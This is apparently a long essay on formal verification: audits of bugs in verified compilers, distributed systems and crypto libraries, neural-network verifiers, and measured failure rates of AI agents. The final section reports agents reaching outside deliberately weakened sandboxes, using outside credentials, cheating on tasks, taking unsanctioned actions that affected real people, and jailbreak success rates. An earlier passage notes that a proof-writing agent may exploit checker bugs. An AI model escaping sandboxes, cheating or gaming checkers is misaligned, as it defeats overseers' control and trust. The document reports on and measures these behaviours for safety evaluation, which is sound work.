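| Summarize a contract | Every quotation appears in the contract | That the summary leaves out nothing important |
| Recommend a drug dose | The dose is below a stated maximum | That the drug is right for this patient |
| Answer a company's email | Replies go only to approved addresses | That the replies are true and sensible |

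In the first two rows, the checker covers nearly everything once people have agreed on the statement. In the last three, it covers only the easy part, and the quality of the result still depends on the model's judgment. Keles similarly contrasts a car's engine, which engineers can specify exactly, with its seat, for which there is no formula. Much of what people ask of a chatbot is hard to specify in the same way as the seat.

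The checker receives only the finished work, so even a perfect specification would not stop an agent with internet access from sending a company's source code to a stranger while writing a valid proof.

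## Bugs found in formally verified software

The people who publish a proof have usually chosen its specification and assumptions themselves. Outside researchers have searched several verified programs for bugs, and their results show how well the proofs' guarantees hold in practice.

### Four audits

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested eleven compilers, including CompCert, using Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs. Each program ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. The testers compile it with several compilers and compare the numbers printed. If one compiler's version prints a different number from the rest, that compiler has almost certainly made a mistake. Csmith has to ensure that every program has only one correct result, which is difficult because the C standard leaves 191 kinds of behavior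 undefined and gives compilers a free choice in 52 other situations.

Researchers using the test generator Csmith reported more than 325 compiler bugs in three years, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert, a formally verified compiler, had six bugs (five by another count) that silently produced wrong code, all in its unproved front end. Two more bugs came from a gap in its formal description of the PowerPC processor, and a handful made the compiler crash. CompCert's developers then extended the proof to cover some of the faulty front-end code. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith found no wrong-code errors, after about six CPU-years of testing.

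*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These systems store copies of the same data on several computers and must keep the copies consistent when machines crash or messages get lost. The researchers read the code and ran it with a tool that duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and made the operating system return errors. They found 16 bugs, but they also spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers agree, and found none.

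*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in the cryptographic libraries libcrux and hpke-rs. Cryspen, which the paper calls CE Labs, maintains both. According to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, Kobeissi's method requires only a text editor and standard command-line tools. The auditor lists the code that the proofs leave out, compares the specifications with the published standards, checks that the prover runs, and compares the documentation with the build settings.

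In 2026, kirancodes fuzzed lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. Its main theorem is that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. kirancodes had Claude run the tests, but first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours.

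The table sorts the bugs by location. It omits CompCert's crashes, for which there is no exact count.

| Audited software | Code with a checked proof | Specification or model | Verification tools and unchecked proofs | Code outside the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 0 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 0 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
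| Total | 0 | 7 | 4 | 28 |

The zeros are partly a matter of definition. If the checker is sound, proved code can't violate its specification, so any misbehavior is attributed to the specification or an assumption. In Verdi, for example, a server crashed because a function generated from proved code ran out of stack memory. Fonseca and colleagues count this bug as outside the proof because the proof didn't cover memory limits. The breakdown of the 39 bugs is more informative. Only 7 were in a specification or model, while 28 were in code that nobody had proved.

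### The code around the proof

All eleven bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in unproved code were in or around the *shim layer*, the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. This layer is typically a few hundred lines long, but nine of the eleven bugs made servers crash or hang. Verdi, for example, was written as if a single call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, so it crashed when the request arrived in pieces. It also erased its old backup before the new one was safely written, so a crash in between lost data. They found no shim bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components.

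CompCert's later history is similar. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, found no bugs in its proved parts. Most of the bugs were in the last step, which expands the finished instructions and prints them as text for the assembler. This code is tedious to write, and some of it rarely runs. One variant of CompCert printed the rare instruction "nand" as "and". A mistake in the routine for copying memory silently produced wrong code on four types of processor. Monniaux and Boulmé note that academics often worry more about how Coq turns proved algorithms into a running program, but no one had found a bug there that affected CompCert. They recommend systematic tests of the printing code instead.

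The hpke-rs library encrypts each message with a *nonce*, a number it must never use twice with the same key. It derives the nonce from a 32-bit message counter, which wraps around to 0 after 2^32 messages. The nonces then repeat, which can let an attacker read or forge messages. A server that sends 1,000 messages a second in one session would reach that point in about 50 days. OSV's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), a public security advisory, rates the bug critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

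Wrap-around also caused the more serious of the two bugs that kirancodes found, which was in the Lean runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24 bytes of memory. If n is close to 2^64, the sum wraps around to about 23, and the program then reads a file into a space far too small for it. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes could trigger this bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. The other bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. The reader accepted any stated file size, so a tiny file could make it request exabytes of memory and crash.

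### Wrong specifications and unchecked proofs

IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. To demonstrate the gap, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to disable the part that discards duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. If a bank relied on it, a duplicated network packet could cause a duplicate payment. IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but did not consider it a bug because, as they understood it, the property they had proved did not include this requirement. They added a comment to the code to make that clear.

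IronFleet's build tool had a worse problem, which made it report success for any program when the prover crashed, even a program that asserted a falsehood. The tool checked the verifier's output for the result of the proof but stopped reading before it reached any message about a crash. The IronFleet download also contained incompatible libraries that made the prover crash, so a user could have installed the system and "verified" a faulty program without seeing a warning.

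Kobeissi and Cryspen also disagreed about whether anyone had run the proofs. Cryspen's chief scientist, Bhargavan, answered Kobeissi's early findings on February 12, 2026, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He acknowledged bugs in unverified components, including one he had introduced himself, but wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, responded with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which describes three errors in specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers.

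One of the errors concerns rounding. ML-KEM expands a compressed number by multiplying it by 3,329, dividing by 2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. A program can round by adding half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before it divides. Cryspen's specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down and belongs in the formula for compression. For d = 1, the specification therefore expanded 0 to 832, when the result should be 0. Another specification left out a step of the encryption. The third error was the *lemma* (an intermediate statement in a proof) that numbers up to 4,095 fit into a single binary digit.

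The library's running code was correct in all three places, so users were not affected. But correct code can't match a wrong specification, and a false lemma has no valid proof, so the prover would have rejected all three if it had checked them. The build settings made the prover accept the relevant modules without checking them, while Cryspen's documentation listed them as verified. Bhargavan had written that Cryspen merges each change only after all the code passes verification. Symbolic Software found no automated script that turned on the full check for the slow modules.

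Bhargavan was right that these were not bugs in the code, but nobody can credit the proofs for that. The code disagreed with the wrong definition, so the proofs could not have been finished, and running them would have exposed the mistakes. Symbolic Software therefore overstates its case when it argues that finished proofs would have shown the code correct against that definition.

That would not have worked for an error Kobeissi found in the specification of another algorithm, ML-DSA. Red Sky Alliance explains that a formula multiplied a number by itself instead of by a second number. The formula was part of an *axiom*, a statement the prover accepts without proof. Kobeissi found the same types of gap in Amazon's verified cryptography, but Amazon runs its proofs automatically and states clearly which parts they cover.

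Engineers can test a specification by deliberately breaking the program. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of code and reruns the verifier. If the proof still passes, either the missing code was unnecessary or the specification is too weak. The tool rediscovered IronFleet's gap after an average of 18 to about 8,000 attempts, depending on which function they targeted. DeepMind applied the same principle when it tested its Signal proof on older, flawed versions of the software.

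Such tests matter more as the trusted part grows. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaProof Code* that the 6.5 million lines of the Signal proof rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor descriptions. If these had the 1 to 3 faults per thousand lines of ordinary code, they would contain 26 to 78 faults. Many such faults would be noticed because they would make a proof fail, as with ML-KEM, but the dangerous ones make the theorem weaker than people think.

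### How much proof lowered the fault rate

Monniaux and Boulmé write that CompCert has many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), which describes a nuclear plant control system that uses CompCert, makes a similar claim. The published measurements support a smaller difference.

Yang and colleagues ran a million random programs through 21 versions of GCC and LLVM. The newest GCC mistranslated 54 of them, and the newest LLVM mistranslated 2. The experiment took a week and a half on 80 processor cores, or about 2.3 core-years. If testing CompCert took as much computing time per program, six CPU-years were enough for about 2.6 million programs. By the 3/p rule, finding no errors in that many tests gives 95% confidence that CompCert's error rate is below 1.2 per million. That is at least 45 times lower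 than GCC's rate but not clearly lower than LLVM's. The CompCert tests probably took less computing time per program because they needed fewer compilers for comparison, which would make the bound tighter.

LLVM's rate had been 300 per million one version earlier. Its developers had fixed many of the bugs Csmith found, so testing and repair can also greatly reduce errors, at least on the kind of program the tester generates. CompCert's theorem also covers programs Csmith never generates.

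HACL\*, an older verified cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux, allows another estimate. Bhargavan reports that it has 135,000 lines generated from verified source and 1,800 lines of unproved connecting code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change the code. Users found bugs in the connecting code more often, so there were at least three. This gives 0.015 faults per thousand lines for the verified part and at least 1.7 for the connecting code, about a hundred times as many. The estimate is very rough because it uses a handful of bugs from the maintainer's own account, and because the connecting code handles differences between computers, where mistakes are easy to make.

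Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of reports on four unverified distributed systems and found none in the verified ones. They warn against comparing the two groups directly, because the unverified systems have many more features and users.

A fifty- to hundredfold reduction in faults in the proved part therefore seems plausible, but the total for the whole program falls much less. Suppose a program has 100 faults spread evenly through its code, and a proof covers 90% of the code and removes 99% of the faults there. About 11 faults remain, 10 of them in the unproved part. Even a perfect proof of that 90% would reduce the total only tenfold.

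### What a proof about an AI system would assume

A proof about a neural network would also have a trusted computing base. The table compares the parts of that base with similar parts of the audited programs.

| Part | What the proof would assume | Record of similar parts |
|---|---|---|
| Code around the network | It passes on inputs and outputs unchanged | Weak: most of the bugs in the audits were in unproved code |
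| Specification and model of the world | They cover the situations and harms that matter | Weak, even where a published standard exists |
| Translation into the prover | The network in the proof is the one that runs | Weak: translators can change a program's meaning |
| Numerical libraries and compilers | They carry out each operation correctly | Weak: both have a record of wrong results |
| GPU arithmetic | Rounding follows the proof's rules | Mixed: the audits found errors in descriptions of chips, not in chips |
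| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | Strong at the core, weak in the surrounding scripts |
| Training code and data | Nothing, if the proof is about the finished weights | Comparable to CompCert's unproved search program |

The code around an AI agent is especially exposed because it often turns text into actions. Verdi used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, so a client could hide a second command inside the text of the first, and the server would carry out both. Code that runs commands from an agent's output can have the same bug, and a proof about the weights would not prevent it.

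The translation step can go wrong without warning. Cryspen uses a tool called hax to translate Rust for its prover. Symbolic Software (2026) wrote valid Rust programs that hax translated into versions with different security properties. The programs also passed ordinary functional tests. They were deliberate demonstrations, not bugs in released software. The equivalent for a neural network would be a proof about the original weights when the company runs a compressed copy with fewer digits per weight.

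Training code can stay outside the trusted computing base, as GCC could in the seL4 proof, if the prover examines the finished weights. But a claim such as "the model was never trained on medical records" is about the training, so it depends on the training code and on the records of the data used.

Proofs about neural networks need more care with arithmetic than proofs about most of the audited programs, because neural networks compute with rounded numbers. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. GPUs add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between chips and library versions. Monniaux and Boulmé mention that compilers may also merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction with a slightly different result. They cite bugs in the square-root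 functions of several releases of SoftFloat, an established arithmetic library. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the real network, unless it leaves a margin larger than the possible rounding error.

The core of a proof checker has a good record. People have found about one critical bug a year in Coq, and Monniaux and Boulmé consider it highly unlikely that someone would exploit one by accident and not notice. Both the record and this reasoning are less reassuring when an AI agent writes the proof, because an agent that has learned to do whatever gets a proof accepted may find such a bug without anyone intending it. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker would reduce the risk.

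The specification is the hardest part to audit. Kobeissi could compare Cryspen's formulas with a published standard, but no such standard exists for a network that detects pedestrians. Engineers could still use the method that exposed IronFleet's gap, for example by training a second network to ignore pedestrians in wheelchairs and trying to prove that it meets the same specification. If the proof succeeds, the specification does not protect people in wheelchairs.

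## Proofs about neural networks

Researchers can also prove things about a trained network's weights, if the property has an exact definition and the network is small enough. Most of these proofs concern *local robustness*. Take an input x, such as a photo of a pedestrian, and let every pixel value change by up to ε. The network f is robust at x if

f(x′) is in S for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in every pixel value i,

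where S is the set of acceptable outputs, for example those in which "pedestrian" gets the highest score.

A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value can go up one brightness step, go down one or stay the same, the property covers about 10^1466 images, far more than anyone could test. But they all look the same to a person, and the proof doesn't apply to a second photo of the same pedestrian.

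### Tracking ranges

The basic method comes from *abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 to prove properties of ordinary programs. The analyzer runs the program on a range of values instead of a single value. For the C function that returns the next whole number, inputs from 0 to 2,000 give results from 1 to 2,001. These fit in sixteen binary digits, so the function can't wrap around on the ferry. Inputs from 0 to 65,535 give results up to 65,536, which doesn't fit, so the analyzer reports a possible error.

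The same approach works on a neural network. Many networks are built from units that compute a weighted sum and then apply *ReLU*, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Here is a network with two such units:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the analyzer computes an upper bound of 2 for y. The true maximum is 1, because y is the absolute value of x. The computed bound is too high because the ranges don't capture the fact that the two terms can never both be 1. An analyzer that tracks only ranges therefore can't prove that y stays below 1.5, even though this is true. It never proves a false statement, because the computed range always contains the true range. Logicians call such a method *sound but incomplete*.

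Splitting the problem at x = 0 fixes this. If x is positive, the second term is 0 and y = x. If x is negative, the first term is 0 and y = −x. Both cases give y ≤ 1. But every unit whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases. Twenty such units can give about a million cases, and 300 can give about 2 × 10^90.

### Reluplex and the worst case

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a tool that avoids many of the splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. The tool temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, fixes the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits into cases only when necessary (*Conv-Reluplex*, 2026).

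One test case was ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. It has 45 networks with 300 units each. Each network receives five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories. One property to verify is that the network never chooses "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This is a much better property than local robustness, because it covers a whole region of situations and expresses something that pilots want.

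Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. Katz and colleagues had shown that such checks can be slow because the problem is *NP-complete*. This means that a method that was fast for every network would also give a fast way to solve thousands of famous problems, and nobody has found a fast way to solve any of them.

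The proof works by disguising one of those problems, 3-SAT, as a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to find true or false values that satisfy all of them. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(b − a − c) then outputs 0 if this clause holds and 1 if it fails. The inputs could also be fractions, so for each variable the network includes

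ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1),

which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between. Adding everything up gives an output that is never negative, and is 0 only for an input that solves the 3-SAT problem. To prove that the output is always positive is to prove that the clauses have no solution.

The 2026 competition included 100 problems of this type, with up to 100 variables, and four of the thirteen tools solved them all. Unless P = NP, NP-completeness means that no method is fast on every network, but a method could still be fast on many of the networks people build.

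### Linear bounds and branching

The best current tools replace ranges with straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, which joins its two end points, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds the two lines, x cancels out, which gives the exact answer, y ≤ 1, without splitting the range.

For a lower bound, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU, but the choice of slope affects how tight the final bound is. If the tool uses slope 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second, it gets y ≥ x, which allows y to be as low as −1. Equal slopes cancel and give y ≥ 0, which is exact. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors and searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, much as training searches for good weights. The α in its name refers to these slopes.

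Lines are not always enough. Add two more units to the network:

z = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(−2x − 1).

The true maximum of z is 1/2, but the best bound from lines is 1. Now split at x = 0. When x is positive, the second and fourth units output 0 and the first outputs x, so only the third is undecided. A line with slope 1/2 below that unit gives

z ≤ x − (2x − 1)/2 = 1/2.

The negative half works the same way. A single split decided three of the four units in each half, so the tool needed two cases instead of sixteen. This procedure, *branch and bound*, computes a bound, splits the problem if the bound is inconclusive, and repeats. The tools also search directly for an input that violates the property, since one counterexample disproves it.

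### What the tools can prove

In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. That percentage overstates its ability, because almost a third of the problems concern networks with only about 4,000 parameters (weights and similar numbers). The table shows its results on seven of the 24 benchmarks.

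| Task | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying photos with small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Reading traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying photos (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
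| Classifying photos (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classifying photos with VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Difficulty depends on more than size. Every problem for VGG-16, the largest network, was solved, while 77 problems remained open for the small transformers, which have less than a thousandth as many parameters. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only a few pixels, so most units stay on or stay off whatever the change. The transformer problems allow changes to every pixel, and the benchmark's designers had removed the ones that a basic method could prove. Transformers also use exponentials and division, which straight lines approximate poorly.

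The traffic-sign row is a warning against relying on test accuracy alone. One of the three networks reads 96% of German test signs correctly, but no tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties for these networks, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them.

Developers can train networks whose robustness is easier to prove, but these networks are less accurate. Ordinary networks correctly classify more than 95% of the photos in CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. Ladner and colleagues report that specially trained networks classified 84% to 85% correctly, and that α,β-CROWN could prove the answer robust to changes of two brightness steps for 60% to 66% of the photos. For changes of eight steps, the figures fell to about 57% and 35%.

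Progress from one year to the next is uneven. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN solved 64.5% of the CIFAR-100 problems that year. In 2026 it solved 80%. Its score on the small transformers fell from 62.5% to 61.5%, but the problems are not identical in the two years, so small differences mean little.

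The verifiers themselves have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The transformer benchmark contains almost no false properties, so it can't expose a tool that wrongly reports proofs. A tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 of its problems, far more than any rival, but had ten bad answers on other benchmarks. Rounding also causes disputes. In 2025 the organizers found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer and not on another.

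These tools are part of the trusted computing base of any claim they support. In the long term, the organizers want to remove them from that base by having each tool output a proof for a separate checker, much as CompCert checks the results of its register search.

### Certificates from sampling

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes a majority vote, without analyzing the network's weights. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this works for large networks, as Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019.

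Suppose the noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and one class wins with probability p, which is more than half. Then no change to the image smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, measured in standard deviations, below which a fraction p of a bell curve lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values. The formula holds because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily, so a class with a large majority around one image must keep at least a small majority around the other.

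Engineers estimate p by sampling, so the 3/p rule applies. If 3,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the engineers can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.999, which gives R = 3.09σ. Three million copies with the same label would take a thousand times as much computing and raise that lower bound to 0.999999, but the radius R would grow only by about half, to 4.75σ.

For σ = 0.25, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the first radius is 0.77. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a VGG-16 image, shifts each value by only half a brightness step.

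Smoothing avoids one weakness of ordinary statistical testing, because the engineers generate the noise themselves and so know its distribution and can make the samples independent. But the guarantee applies only to the vote across noisy runs, so every certified answer requires thousands of them, and there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

Other sampling methods support only a weaker claim, that *most* inputs near x are safe, which is easy to mistake for a proof. The competition tool NNV, which uses one such method for larger networks, reported in 2025 that 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties held. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's verdicts were wrong. Bad inputs can occupy so little of a region that random samples almost never hit them, but an attacker can still find them by searching.

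### Transformers and language models

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, so researchers have had to define small changes to text in other ways. *CluCERT* (2025) uses smoothing to certify that a text classifier's answer stays the same no matter how an attacker replaces up to d tokens in a sentence. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) bounds how often a model fails on random variants of a prompt. Its experiments permit a failure ratio of 10%, and the paper still describes its guarantees as conservative. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) presents the first certificates for generated text, including an agent's tool calls, against attackers who tamper with the training data.

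Proofs that work through the weights now extend to GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that the model's most likely next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, too many to compare one by one, so the method checks the top 20 carefully and covers the rest with a cruder bound. In one comparison of 50 samples, half passed the careful check and failed certification only because of the cruder bound.

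A small range around a word's numbers may not contain any other word, so a certificate for that range can be valid without covering a single typing error. The certificate also covers only one token of output, so an answer of 500 tokens needs 500 certificates. A language model feeds each token it writes back into its input, so if one certificate fails, the rest of the text may be completely different. The 2026 survey of attacks lists this token-by-token writing and instruction-following among the things that remain hard to certify.

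When a proof attempt on a transformer fails, engineers can't easily tell whether the property is false or the bounds are too loose. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026), which tries to guarantee that an edit has removed a skill from a network, also attacks the edited network. The tool certifies the claim for changes up to a certain size, and the attack finds the smallest change that it can use to break the claim. The true limit lies between these two sizes, so if they are close, the proof method has little room to improve.

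Developers of the leading models rarely publish parameter counts, but the largest models with public weights have around a trillion parameters. That is about 8,000 times as many as this version of GPT-2 and 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. It is more than ten million times as many as the vision transformers, for which the best tool leaves more than a third of the problems unresolved.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

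Bound propagation treats the weights as arbitrary numbers. If researchers understand how a network reaches its answers, they can use that understanding to write a shorter proof, just as the seL4 team used its programmers' explanations of why the code was safe. The attempt to find such explanations for neural networks is called *mechanistic interpretability*.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this on very small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. They wanted to prove a lower bound on accuracy, the share of all possible lists that the network gets right.

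If the list has four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running the network on all of them is a valid proof of its exact accuracy. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the length of the list. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10^4701 possible inputs.

A shorter proof relies on how the network works. The network's single attention layer gives most weight to the largest number and then copies that number to the output. For each of about 4,000 pairs of numbers, the proof can calculate how much more weight the layer gives the larger one, then combine the results. Because it doesn't check whole lists, it has to assume that all the unfavorable effects occur together, even if no real list combines them. The bound it proves is therefore lower than the true accuracy. For the same reason, the range method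 allowed y = 2 when each term was at most 1.

Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations of a network gave tighter bounds for a proof of a given length. A vague or mistaken explanation produces a long proof or a useless bound, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to grade explanations. Two later groups have also used the method.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call *compounding structureless errors*. A trained network does roughly what the explanation describes, plus many small deviations with no pattern. If there are 1,000 deviations of 0.01 each, with random signs, they mostly cancel and typically sum to about 0.3. Checking each sign would make the proof long, so a short proof can only bound the sum at 10. In a network with many layers, each layer can magnify the excess in the bound from the layer before. Gross and colleagues suggest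 settling for estimates of the typical case instead of worst-case proofs, but such estimates don't provide a guarantee that covers every input.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead changes the network to fit the explanation. It replaces one small mechanism for handling quotation marks, in a model the size of GPT-2, with a short symbolic program. It then proves several properties of the result for a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The paper notes that this does not verify the original GPT-2.

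### Scale and the missing property

Even if a verifier could settle any exact question about a trillion-parameter model overnight, it could not prove that the model's output is harmless, which is what its users care about, because harmlessness has no formula. Users could check whether the next token stays the same under small changes to the prompt, but a model that reliably gives instructions for making a poison would pass. They could also check whether the model can ever output a particular sentence, but a model that passed could still express the same thing in other words.

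The safeNLP benchmark shows that this obstacle is separate from scale. Its networks are so small that α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems. The networks sort sentences into two classes, for instance to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The intended property is that the answer stays the same when a user rephrases the question. To make that exact, the benchmark generates variants of each sentence, uses a language model to turn each variant into 30 numbers, and draws the smallest box around the results. The theorem covers every point in the box. A new paraphrase may fall outside it, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The theorem also does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

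Another option is to define "harmful" as whatever a second network labels harmful. A proof would then show that the first model never writes anything the second one flags. The proof would not protect against harmful text that the second network misses, and a model trained to satisfy the property might learn to produce such text.

These proofs are already valuable when the property is exact and the network is small. Two benchmarks in the competition involve neural-network controllers with fewer than 5,000 parameters, including one for a simulated drone. α,β-CROWN settled every problem in both. The properties cover whole regions of possible states, and engineers in control theory had defined them long before anyone used neural networks. The proofs still depend on a model of the world. In the drone benchmark, that model is itself a small network trained to imitate the drone's physics, so the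 proof's value depends on how accurate the imitation is.

AI can help with scale. Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in 2026, was written with Claude over two months. It solved 98% as many problems as α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of research, and had no answers marked incorrect. Agents that write millions of lines of proof could also work through explanations too long for people, checking each deviation instead of assuming the worst about all of them. But if no explanation of why a large model's weights work is simpler than the weights themselves, even a better prover can't find a short proof.

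In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that people don't have to deploy the network and could instead deploy verified programs written by AI. He reports that AI systems succeeded on 27% of verified-programming tasks in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, and expects these rates to rise quickly. Deploying such programs would avoid the scale problem for a task with an exact specification, like collision avoidance, but not for open-ended conversation.

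## Failure rates measured in language models and agents

Nobody can prove that a chatbot's conversation is harmless, so developers give their models sample tasks and count the failures. Recently measured rates range from 39% to below 0.01%, depending largely on how hard the test is and what counts as a failure.

### Recent measurements

An AI agent usually works in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakens the sandbox, gives the agent a routine task and leaves something outside that would help finish it. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misaligned behavior far less often than earlier models did. The failure rate therefore depends on whether reaching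 outside counts as a failure by itself.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how often models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%. The table lists four other measurements.

| Model and test | What counts as a failure | Rate |
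|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, weakened sandbox | Using credentials or files from outside | 39% of scenarios |
| Opus 5.5, weakened sandbox | Same | 3.3% of scenarios |
| Mythos 5.2, weakened sandbox | Same | 3.1% of scenarios |
| Mythos 5, hacking exercise with internet access | Unsanctioned action | 9 of 43 runs (21%) |
| Mythos Preview, computer tasks with instructions not to cheat | Cheating | 3.8% |
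| A guarded Claude model, 2025 jailbreak test | Harmful answer | 4.4% of 10,000 prompts |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, monitored work | Unwanted action | under 0.01% of completions |

The hacking exercise is from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model's actions affected real people and organizations. *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, gives the cheating rate and compares it with 31.6% for the earlier Opus 4.6. The last row is from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

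A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks on a Claude model. The success rate was 86% without extra protection and 4.4% when separate classifiers screened the inputs and outputs. Refusal tests also have to count the harmless requests a model refuses, because a model that refuses everything would pass any jailbreak test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 shows the trade-off. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 as an agent helped with legitimate security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often.

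Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. Nine failures in 43 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 36%. Even with 1,000 scenarios per model, chance could easily explain the difference between 3.1% and 3.3%, but not the drop from 39%.

### What the rates mean on the older scale

The sandbox percentages apply only to tasks in which the agent has a way out and a reason to use it. Engineers judge a relief valve similarly, by how it performs on the rare occasions when the pressure rises. It is therefore reasonable to treat 3.1% as a probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an opportunity to break out. That falls within SIL 1, the weakest band, which covers probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Mythos 5's 39% is too high for any SIL band.

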